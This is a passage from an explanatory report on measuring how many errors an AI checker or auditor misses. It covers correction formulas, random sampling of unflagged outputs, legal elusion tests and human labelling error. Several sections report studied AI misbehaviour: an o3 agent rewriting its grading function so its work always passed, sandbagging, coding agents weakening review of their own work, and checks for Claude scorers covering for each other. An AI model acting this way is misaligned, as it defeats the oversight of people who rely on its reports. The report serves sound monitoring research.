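Some teams don't read the flags and simply report how many there are, for example "the judge found problems in 10% of conversations". That percentage includes false alarms and leaves out misses. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The formula follows from the two sources of flags, which are real errors and false alarms:

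flag rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the correction. With a flag rate of 10%, recall of 60% and specificity of 95%, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%. That is close to the flag rate because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. If recall were only 20%, the same flag rate would mean a true rate of 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%.

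Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to a hypothetical gate that flags 10% of its cases and has recall close to what they had measured for the ordering agent:

| Assumed specificity | Recall 18% | Recall 20% | Recall 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 53% | 47% | 43% |
| 95% | 38% | 33% | 29% |

The true rate would be about three to six times the flag rate. The researchers present this only as a rough illustration, because they had not measured specificity. The formula also needs the share of individual errors that the pipeline caught, but their recall figure was the share of recurring problems it caught. They suggest having people label about 200 turns to get proper figures.

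Reviewing flagged cases can't measure recall, which requires data from outside those cases, but it can give a close estimate of specificity when errors are rare. The month's 8,000 false alarms are about 0.8% of all correct outputs whether the checker missed 500 errors or 18,000, so specificity is about 99.2% in either case.

Even when the recall estimate is accurate, the correction can be unstable because it divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is small for a weak checker. With recall of 20% and specificity of 95%, the divisor is 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the corrected estimate by almost seven points. If the checker flags errors and correct outputs equally often, the divisor is zero and the correction can't be calculated.

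The correction also fails when the gate flags nothing, as in the batch of 100 ordering conversations where people confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none. With a flag rate of zero, the formula's numerator is specificity − 1, which is zero if the gate never raises false alarms and negative otherwise. The estimated true rate therefore can't be above zero for any positive recall. With the recall measured on that batch, which was also zero, and a specificity of 100%, the formula gives 0/0.

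Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flag rate of 0% puts no limit on the true error rate unless there is independent human data. Such data could be used to estimate the checker's recall, the share of real errors it flags, and so to calculate a limit. If a checker flags none of 100 conversations, its long-run flag rate is probably below 3%. The true error rate is then probably below 3.3% if recall is 90%, or below 30% if recall is 10%. If recall is zero, the true error rate could be anything.

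### AI auditors on transcripts that people had labelled

Researchers can measure recall and false alarms together by running checkers on transcripts that people have already judged. Hall and Thompson did this in October 2026 with MALT, a METR collection of agent transcripts from software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour. The checkers were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had tested the year before, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

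At a false-alarm rate of 5%, where an auditor flags 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all of the *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a better score. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that graded its work so that the work always passed, and every auditor flagged it. The best auditors also caught about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do.

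The sandbagging figure is less certain to apply to real cases. Most of those transcripts are in effect planted errors, because the researchers told the models to do badly and then edited the instruction out of their written reasoning.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts when given METR's original prompt. Changing the prompt would probably have solved this. A pipeline should record a refusal as an unread output, because software that looks only for flags could easily count it as a pass.

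A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but most transcripts in ordinary use are harmless, and 5% of them is a large number. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the test, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of 40%. If the false-alarm rate was 5% and recall was nearly complete, about 3% of the transcripts would have to contain misbehaviour to produce that ratio. Precision drops quickly when misbehaviour is rarer, as this calculation for 100,000 transcripts and a recall of 98% shows:

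| Transcripts with misbehaviour | Real catches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 3% | 2,940 | 4,850 | 38% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

If the company in the earlier example used such an auditor on its million outputs, it would catch 3,920 of the 4,000 errors but also raise 49,800 false alarms. Reading all the flags would take about 1,800 hours a month, or 11 people instead of two. To get back to 8,000 false alarms, the company would have to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.8%, and the auditor would then catch fewer errors.

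Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not yet practical when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, since an estimate can account for both missed cases and false alarms. If an auditor with recall of 80% and specificity of 95% flags 8% of transcripts, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true rate of 4%.

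That estimate depends heavily on the specificity figure. If specificity were 94%, the true rate would be 2.7%, and if it were 96%, the true rate would be 5.3%. The method fails when misbehaviour is rare. When 0.1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, the same auditor flags 5.08% of them, compared with 5% when none do. In a sample of 10,000 transcripts, chance alone typically moves the flag rate by about 0.2 points, which would hide that 0.08-point difference. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore applies best to fairly common behaviour, such as cheating on tests, and much less to rare acts of sabotage.

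### The review of 133 million contractor exchanges

Anthropic had to search for very rare cases after it found that its biological-risk classifiers had been off for contractors' traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed the fault. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access during the eleven months, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn, with instructions to flag harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts:

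| Source of the transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| **Total** | **1,197** | **92** |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, though a few conversations involved knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

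This is good evidence for the 62 transcripts in the last group, because staff read them all. It is weaker for the red-teaming group, because finding nothing in a random 30 of the 378 transcripts still leaves room for misuse in up to about 35 of them. This group also deserves particular attention because the label "red-teaming" does not prove that a transcript was harmless. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's account, one of the company's vendors could probably have hired someone with harmful intentions before April 2026, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough.

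The Next Web's account does not mention Anthropic reading a sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. If Anthropic read none of them, the review provides no estimate of how much misuse the scan missed. Even if only one exchange in a million contained misuse that the scan missed, that would be 133 exchanges, more than twice the number of transcripts in the group that staff read in full.

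Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the fault increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument is useful because it doesn't depend on the scan's recall. The company is more concerned that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) agrees that this is the right worry, because such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, since the company discovered their break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts.

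The red-teaming transcripts could help fill the gap in the review. Contractors wrote them to provoke harmful answers, so the ones about biology work much like planted errors. If Anthropic can count the biology transcripts from the contractors' assignments rather than from Sonnet 5's flags, the share that Sonnet 5 flagged would give a rough estimate of its recall. That estimate might be too high for real misuse, because red-teamers, unlike people planning an attack, have no reason to disguise harmful requests from the company.

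## Sampling the unflagged outputs and estimating what was missed

To find out how many errors a checker misses, people have to read some of the outputs it did not flag. If a computer picks those outputs at random, the share that contain errors is a fair estimate of the error rate among all unflagged outputs, and it includes errors in blind spots that nobody has thought of. The main difficulty is that missed errors are usually rare, so even a large sample may contain only a handful.

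### Drawing the sample

The team first lists every output from the period, except those that people have already reviewed. The list should come from billing or computing records, because the checker's own log omits anything it never received. It should include outputs that the checker refused to judge and, as a separate group, any whose flags a filter discarded. The estimate won't cover outputs missing from the list, because they can't be sampled.

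The team also has to decide what counts as one item, such as a message, a session or a whole task. Suppose the month's 990,000 unflagged outputs came from 99,000 sessions of ten outputs each, and 0.2% of the outputs contain an error. Then 2% of sessions contain an error if each error is in a different session, but only 0.2% do if the errors come ten to a session. The team should use the same unit it uses to count confirmed errors, because it can't calculate recall from counts in different units. For an agent, a whole task is often the better unit because some errors only show up across several steps, but tasks take much longer to read. A team that samples single messages should still let reviewers see the rest of the session.

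The team should choose the sample using random numbers and ignore the checker's scores. If someone takes the first 100 outputs every Monday, or the ones that look interesting, the team can't tell what the sample represents. Readers also shouldn't swap a long or confusing output for an easier one. A lost or unreadable output stays in the sample as "unknown". Even a few unknowns matter a lot when the error rate is low. If readers find 6 errors in a sample of 3,000 outputs but can't open 30 of the outputs, the sample could contain anywhere from 6 to 36 errors.

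People then label the outputs without seeing the checker's verdicts. The calculations that follow assume these labels are correct.

### From six errors to an estimate of recall

Suppose the company draws 3,000 of its 990,000 unflagged outputs, which takes 100 hours to read at two minutes each, and readers find 6 errors:

unflagged error rate = 6 / 3,000 = 0.2%

misses = 0.2% × 990,000 = 1,980

recall = 2,000 / (2,000 + 1,980) ≈ 50%

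Another sample of the same size could easily have contained 3 errors or 10. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.07% to 0.44%, which corresponds to about 730 to 4,300 missed errors and recall of 73% to 32%. The company now knows that its checker misses a substantial share of errors, but not whether it catches a third of them or nearly three-quarters. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that people who rely on the single best estimate can accept a seriously incomplete document search as thorough.

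Narrowing the interval would take a lot of reading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a paper on software that sorts legal documents, calculates that a margin of 5 percentage points on recall requires a random sample with about 385 relevant documents. At the company's overall error rate of 0.4%, a sample would need about 96,000 outputs to include 385 errors. Because reviewers have already read every flagged output, only the number of misses is uncertain, and a sample of about 48,000 unflagged outputs would be enough, though reading them would still take 1,600 hours.

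A low error rate among unflagged outputs can make a checker look better than it is. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, used an initial filter to screen bug reports. People read 600 of the roughly 6,700 reports that the filter had excluded and found 4 that belonged in the study, so the filter was right about 99.33% of the sample. But only 264 relevant reports had passed the filter, and a rate of 4 in 600 suggests that it wrongly excluded about 45 in total. Its estimated recall, the share of relevant reports that it let through, was therefore 85%, with an interval from 70% to 95%.

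*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the exact relationship between the two measures:

unflagged error rate = overall error rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share flagged)

The company's unflagged error rate is 0.4% × 0.5 / 0.99, or 0.2%. Even a checker that caught no errors would have an unflagged error rate of only 0.4%. Once the overall error rate and the share flagged are known, recall and the unflagged error rate can each be calculated from the other, so a company that reports both gives no more evidence than if it had reported one.

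A sample's "margin of error" can also mislead. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), when vendors of legal software advertise a margin of ±2% at 95% confidence, they mean only a random sample of about 2,400 documents. A margin of 2 percentage points is too wide to be useful when the error rate is 0.2%. Reporting the number of errors found and the number of outputs read is more useful, because anyone can calculate a confidence interval from them.

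### When the sample contains no errors

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A team that finds no errors in *n* outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 paper called *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

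If the company's 3,000 outputs had all been correct, the unflagged error rate would be at most 0.1%. There could still be 990 misses, so recall would be at least 2,000 / 2,990, or about 67%. To show a higher recall, the company needs a larger clean sample:

clean outputs needed = 3 × *U* × *R* / (*F* × (1 − *R*))

where *U* is the number of unflagged outputs, *F* is the number of confirmed errors and *R* is the recall to be shown.

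| Recall to be shown | Most misses allowed | Clean outputs needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 50 hours |
| 80% | 500 | 5,900 | 200 hours |
| 90% | 222 | 13,400 | 450 hours |
| 95% | 105 | 28,000 | 940 hours |

A good checker can still fail such a test. If the true recall were 97.5%, there would be about 51 misses in the month, and a sample of 28,000 would have only a 23% chance of containing none. If the sample contained one miss, the company would have needed to sample about 45,000 outputs to show 95% recall.

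Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't show that errors are rare. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a set of reference answers that a language model extracted from clinical trial documents. Two experts agreed with the model on all 24 random items they checked and confirmed 35 of the 40 items about which it was least confident. The researchers estimated from these results that the answers were about as accurate as fully manual labelling by two people working separately. But finding no errors in 24 items is compatible with an error rate of up to 12% among the items the model was more confident about.

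The rule also assumes that readers notice every error. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for this in planning a search for flaws in tests of AI agents. Perfect readers would need 60 clean transcripts to rule out a flaw in 5% or more of transcripts. Its plan is based on people noticing 80% of flaws, which raises the number to 75. An AI scanner that notices only half would need 120.

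The team should fix the sample size before it starts reading. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A team that draws a new sample every month and publishes the first error-free one has a 46% chance of getting one within a year. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a related problem in legal work. Teams often use the same sample to decide when to stop searching and to report how well the search went, which biases the reported interval. Drawing a fresh sample for the final report avoids this.

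### Reading more where errors are likely

A team can get more errors from the same amount of reading by sampling some groups of outputs more heavily. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged outputs scored just below the threshold and the other 950,000 scored low. The company reads 1,500 from each group:

| Group | Outputs | Read | Errors found | Each error stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
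| Near the threshold | 40,000 | 1,500 | 30 | 26.7 | 800 |
| Low score | 950,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 633 | 633 |
| **Total** | **990,000** | **3,000** | **31** | | **1,433** |

An output near the threshold had a 1,500 in 40,000 chance of being drawn, so each error found there stands for 26.7 errors in the group. In general, the estimate adds up 1/*π* for every error found, where *π* is that output's chance of selection. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. It works however much the chances differ, provided that the team records them and none is zero.

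The estimated recall is 2,000 / 3,433, or 58%. Dividing the 31 errors by the 3,000 sampled outputs would have given an error rate of about 1% and more than 10,000 misses. That is too high, because near-threshold outputs make up a much larger share of the sample than of the stream.

This sample contained five times as many errors as the simple one, but the estimate is not much more precise. The single error found in the low-score group is compatible with about 16 to 3,500 misses in that group. Even if the estimate of 800 misses near the threshold were exactly right, recall could be anywhere from 32% to 71%.

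Jerzy Neyman's rule for dividing a sample makes the reading in each group proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is its error rate. In this example, the rule assigns about 2,440 of the 3,000 reads to the low-score group and 560 to the near-threshold group. The typical error in the estimated number of misses would be about 550, compared with 650 for the equal split and 690 for a simple random sample. The company can't know the error rates in advance, but a small pilot sample gives a rough idea.

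Reading only outputs near the threshold would be the worst choice, even though it finds the most errors. If the company read all 3,000 outputs from there, it would find about 60 errors, estimate 800 misses, give or take about 200, and report a recall of 71%. That figure would leave out every error the checker had confidently passed, which is where blind spots are.

Mohl and colleagues used this kind of weighting to test their AI scanners. They aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate recall. If 10% of transcripts contained a flaw, random sampling would have required reading around 1,000. Even with the extra flagged transcripts, they struggled to find 100 flaws. Estimated recall for one scanner that looked for broken tools was 74%, with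 an interval from 42% to 100%.

A second checker can also help to form the groups. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, studied a pipeline that compares AI-written answers about heart disease with European guidelines, one claim at a time. A stronger model re-examined 300 claims that the checker had accepted. A doctor then read all the claims it disputed and a random sample of the rest, without seeing either model's verdict:

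| Second model's view | Claims | Read by the doctor | Wrong | Estimated wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Agreed with the checker | 289 | 89 | 2 | 6.5 |
| **Total** | **300** | **100** | **5** | **9.5 (3.2%)** |

The disputed claims were wrong twelve times as often as the others, so they were a good place to look for errors. But about two-thirds of the estimated errors were among the claims that both models accepted, and a team that read only the disputed claims would have missed those errors. The second model, GPT-5.4, had also written the original answers, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

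The interval for the 3.2% error rate runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. That gives an estimated 452 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, with a range of 95 to 963. People had confirmed 284 of the checker's initial flags as real errors, so its recall would be around 39%, with a range of 23% to 75%.

Besides dividing the stream by score, a company can divide it by whether the checker read each output. If the checker reads only 60% of outputs, the company could sample the unread 40% as a separate group. A high error rate in that group would suggest that the checker should read more outputs, while a high rate among the outputs it had read would suggest a problem with the checker or its inputs.

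### The test of discarded documents in legal review

Courts have supervised this kind of sampling for years. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Software often ranks the documents, and lawyers may never read the ones it ranks low. An *elusion test* checks a random sample of the documents set aside for any relevant ones. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan in which the parties could not agree on whether the plaintiff had handed over all its relevant emails. A court-appointed official had the plaintiff carry out an elusion test.

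A more thorough version appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). The order requires a sample of 3,000 documents from three groups, each of which has a counterpart in an AI pipeline:

| Group | Documents sampled | Counterpart in an AI pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judged relevant | 500 | Confirmed flags |
| Reviewers judged irrelevant | 500 | Dismissed flags |
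| Software excluded from review | 2,000 | Unflagged outputs |

A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 documents in one mixed pile, with no sign of where each came from or of any earlier judgments about it. The parties then scale up the results from each group to estimate recall.

Sampling all three groups matters because mistakes by human reviewers also reduce recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of legal document specialists, warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall. The same would happen in the running example if reviewers had wrongly dismissed 480 correct flags. With 2,000 confirmed errors, 480 wrongly dismissed and 1,980 never flagged, the whole pipeline's recall is 2,000 / 4,460, or 45%. Using the unflagged sample alone would have given an estimate of 50%. The checker's own recall is higher than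 both, at 56%, because it had flagged the 480.

The Illinois order treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't make any figure decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or only repeat what the review had already found. An AI team should assess its sampled misses the same way. Missing six outputs that ignore an allergy gives the same recall estimate as missing six with clumsy sentences, but calls for a very different response.

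A later order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), bases the sample size on the precision required. The parties first sample the documents judged relevant, then sample enough of the rest to estimate recall to within 3 percentage points. They can stop at 2,500 documents if they can't reach that precision. In the running example, a sample of 2,500 unflagged outputs would contain about 5 errors, and recall could be anywhere between 30% and 76%. A company can therefore borrow the procedure from these cases, but should calculate its own sample size.

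### Using the checker's verdicts on everything else

A sample of 3,000 makes no use of the checker's verdicts on the other outputs. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines those verdicts with a small set of human labels. The method takes the checker's flag rate on everything, then corrects it by the average mistake the checker made on the labelled sample:

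error rate = flag rate + share of misses in the sample − share of false alarms in the sample

Suppose people label 3,000 outputs drawn from the full million, both flagged and unflagged, and find 6 misses and 24 false alarms. Adding the misses to the 1% of outputs that were flagged and subtracting the false alarms gives an estimated error rate of 1% + 0.2% − 0.8% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors in the month.

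The correction requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the stream being checked. A sample of flagged cases, or of last year's outputs, could give the wrong correction. The checker doesn't have to be accurate, and its mistakes don't have to follow a pattern.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which relies on estimates of the checker's recall and specificity. They also tested a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which counts each flag as a fraction of an error and estimates that fraction from the labels. In simulations, the tuned version usually gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the plain one. When the checker's recall and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

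Chen and colleagues then used AI judges to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The judges' uncorrected verdicts were sometimes so biased that 90% intervals based on them never contained the true figure. The tuned method's intervals contained it about as often as they should, and were about 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost useless, at 76 to 96 points wide.

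These simulations covered error rates from 10% to 90%, and the method helps much less when errors are rare. Using the paper's formulas, the approximate 95% margins for the company's error rate of 0.4% would be:

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Labels on 3,000 random outputs | ±0.23 |
| The same labels with plain prediction-powered inference | ±0.36 |
| The same labels with the tuned version | ±0.21 |
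| The same labels with the Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.69 |
| All 10,000 flags read, plus 3,000 random unflagged outputs | ±0.16 |

The plain version does worse than ignoring the checker because most of the checker's mistakes are false alarms, and the sample contains too few of them to estimate their share precisely. The tuned version largely avoids this problem by counting each flag as about 0.2 of an error, but it gains very little. If reviewers read all the flags anyway, the company would do better to use its extra labels on unflagged outputs.

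The calculation is different for common errors. If 10% of outputs were wrong and the checker had 80% recall and 95% specificity, the tuned version would make each human label about as informative as almost two human labels used alone. That could be useful to a team that wants to know how often a chatbot gives an unhelpful answer but can't read many flags.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same kind of data to test whether an error rate is below a chosen limit. Their method estimates the judge's recall, *r*, and false-alarm rate, *f*, from human labels. It then converts the limit on errors, *α*, into a limit on flags:

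flag limit = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *α*

Because these estimates are uncertain, the method certifies the model only if the flag rate is far enough below this limit, which is meant to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model at about 5%. Like prediction-powered inference, the method assumes that the human-labelled and judge-labelled outputs come from the same stream. It also needs reliable estimates of *r* and *f*.

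Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 0.5% of its outputs contain errors. With recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, the flag limit is about 1.05%. The actual flag rate is 1%, only 0.05 points below that limit. With 3,000 human labels, the margin of error in the false-alarm rate alone is about 0.3 points, so the result would be inconclusive.

Feng and colleagues prove that, with large datasets, adding the judge gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone only if

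(*r* − *f*)² > [*α*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*e* + (1 − *α*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *e*)] / [*e*(1 − *e*)]

where *e* is the true error rate. For the company, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is about 2.4, so the human labels would work better on their own. In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, a good judge did improve the test, although prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Neither method matched a hypothetical test in which the judge's recall and false-alarm rate were known exactly. The researchers also warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

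### Errors that come in clusters

The intervals for a simple random sample assume that each output provides separate evidence. That assumption fails if the company saves time by drawing 300 sessions and reading ten outputs from each, because an agent that misunderstands a task at the start may repeat the same mistake throughout. The number of independent outputs that would give the same precision is roughly

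effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of outputs, *k* is the number per session and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same session. With 3,000 outputs, ten per session and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample is about 810. If all 3,000 are clean, the limit on the error rate is then 0.37% instead of 0.1%, and the lowest plausible recall falls from 67% to 35%. Drawing one output from each of 3,000 sessions avoids most of this loss, but readers need more time to understand 3,000 different sessions.

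Errors can also cluster by user. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to examine about 5,000 public coding sessions and found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their own work in 1.9% of them. One user accounted for almost half of these cases, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agent to break. Without that user, the rate might have been nearer 1%. An interval that treats all the sessions as independent would therefore be too narrow for predicting what other users would see. One solution is to resample whole users when calculating the interval, so that it reflects how much the rate depends on any one of them.

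Transluce's 1.9% also leaves out errors that the judge missed. A second model tried to refute only the severe verdicts, so it could lower the count but not raise it.

The same mistake can recur even when outputs come from different sessions. Two of the five wrong claims in Masimov and colleagues' sample were the same incorrect heart-rate threshold, repeated in different answers. Both count towards the error rate, but they show only one weakness in the checker. A team should report how many distinct mistakes it found as well as the total.

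### Sampling every week while the pipeline changes

A company that can't spare 100 hours at once can read 50 outputs every week, which takes less than two hours at two minutes each. After a year, it will have read 2,600. If all of them are correct, the average error rate among unflagged outputs is at most about 0.12%. If every month also resembles the one in the example, the year has up to 13,700 misses alongside 24,000 confirmed errors, so recall is at least 64%.

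Long agent transcripts take far more time to review. At half an hour each, reviewing 50 a week would take 25 hours. Anthropic's staff reviewed about 50 flagged transcripts a week in April 2026, so adding an equal number of random ones would have roughly doubled the reading. Such a sample could still be worthwhile because it would provide evidence about recall.

Combining a year's samples gives an average error rate for the year, which may differ from the current pipeline's rate. Suppose the company changed its model six weeks ago and has read only 300 outputs since then. Even if all 300 were correct, the current rate could still be as high as 1%. The earlier 2,300 clean outputs came from a different pipeline. The same applies when the company changes the checker's prompt, its threshold or the tools available to the producer. After a major change, the team should immediately draw a larger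 sample and estimate the new rate separately.

Weekly samples can also reveal a serious new fault. If a change causes undetected errors in 1% of unflagged outputs, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one in the first week, and the chance rises to 87% within four weeks. Samples are much less useful for detecting small changes. If the company finds 6 errors in 3,000 outputs one month and 12 in 3,000 the next, the estimated rate has doubled, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

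### What Anthropic's manual review can support

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers had spent "tens of hours" reading transcripts in important settings, such as the monitoring of training and the scoring of behavioural tests. They chose a "substantial minority" of this material by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. They did not find many important misses, or any sign that the AI scorers were deliberately changing their scores.

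Reviewing random transcripts as well as flagged ones gives better evidence about misses than reviewing flagged ones alone. The company was looking for signs that Claude models were covering for one another, and even a small random sample can detect a widespread failure. If one transcript in ten had contained serious misbehaviour that the scorers passed, 50 random transcripts would almost certainly have included at least one case.

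But the statement gives no sample size, so readers can't use it to put a limit on the miss rate. Anthropic's description fits two scenarios with very different limits. If researchers spent two minutes on each transcript, they would have read 1,500 in fifty hours. If they chose a third of those at random and found no misses, the miss rate would be at most 0.6%. If they spent ten minutes on each, they would have read only 300. If they chose a third of those without using scores, and only half of that third at random, finding no misses in the 50 random transcripts would give a limit of 6%.

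Even these limits are too favourable, because "not many" important misses could still mean some. It is also unclear which misses the researchers considered important. Text searches are useful for finding particular problems, but the transcripts they return can't be treated as a random sample when making an estimate. The statement doesn't mention the separate monitoring of staff's use of agents, so the result may not apply to that monitoring.

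Anthropic could make the result much more informative by reporting the random sample separately, with its size and the number of misses found. For example, if researchers had found one important miss in 400 randomly chosen transcripts, an outsider could calculate that such misses probably occurred in 0.006% to 1.4% of all transcripts.

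## Judging the sampled outputs correctly

The estimates so far assume that people label every sampled output correctly. Correct labeling is harder for unflagged outputs than for flagged ones. A flag usually comes with a score, category or comment that shows the reviewer where to look, and in the running example one flag in five is right. An unflagged output has no such hint, and only one in 500 contains an error. At two minutes an output, a reviewer will go about 17 hours between errors.

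### People miss more errors when errors are rare

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial images of luggage for a target object. When half of the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been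 missed in the normal workload. The radiologists also knew the later session was a study, but they probably had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's ability to tell targets from other items barely changed with prevalence. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The shift toward demanding more evidence was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because hearing "correct" after almost every "nothing here" strengthens the habit of giving that answer. The estimated average shift may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

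It is unclear how far this applies to reading transcripts. The experiments all involved searching images, and in most of them 2% to 5% of the images contained targets, far more than the 0.2% of unflagged outputs that contain errors. People reading a sample also normally get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorting items without feedback included more doubtful items in a category as it became rarer. A reader who hasn't seen an error for two days might likewise start marking clumsy sentences as errors.

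Studies of text show that readers miss a lot, although these studies don't isolate the effect of rarity. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a trial in which one person screening research abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

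### How labelling mistakes distort the estimate

Even a careful reader will sometimes mark a good output as wrong. If that happens with 1% of good outputs, a reader checking a sample of 3,000 with 6 real errors will mark about 36 outputs as wrong, 30 of which are fine. The company would then estimate 11,880 misses instead of 1,980, and a recall of 14% for its checker instead of 50%.

The reader, like the checker, can misjudge outputs, and the Rogan–Gladen correction addresses this problem. If 0.2% of outputs contain an error and the reader wrongly marks 0.2% or more of the good ones, about half or more of the marks will be false. Few people can stay below that rate over 3,000 outputs.

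A second person can fix this by rereading all 36 marked outputs, which takes a little over an hour, or three hours at a more careful five minutes each. If that person rejects all 30 false marks, the estimate returns to 50%, and if they miss 3 of them, it is 40%.

The second person never sees the outputs that the first reader passed, so a real error among them stays lost:

| First reader | Second reading of marks | Errors counted | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
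|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all 6, wrongly marks 30 | No | 36 | 11,880 | 14% |
| Catches all 6, wrongly marks 30 | Yes | 6 | 1,980 | 50% |
| Catches 4, wrongly marks 30 | Yes | 4 | 1,320 | 60% |
| Catches 2, wrongly marks 30 | Yes | 2 | 660 | 75% |

The table assumes that the second reader removes every false mark and keeps every real error. The checker looks better when the first reader misses more errors. Rereading some of the outputs that the first reader passed doesn't help much, because if the first reader missed 2 errors, a random sample of 500 of those outputs has only a 31% chance of including at least one of them.

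### Two people reading the same 80 conversations

Two people labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues. They worked separately, using the same definitions, and did not see the AI judge's grades, its bug notes or the gate's verdict.

| | B found a defect | B found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found a defect | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| A found none | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 9 | 71 | 80 |

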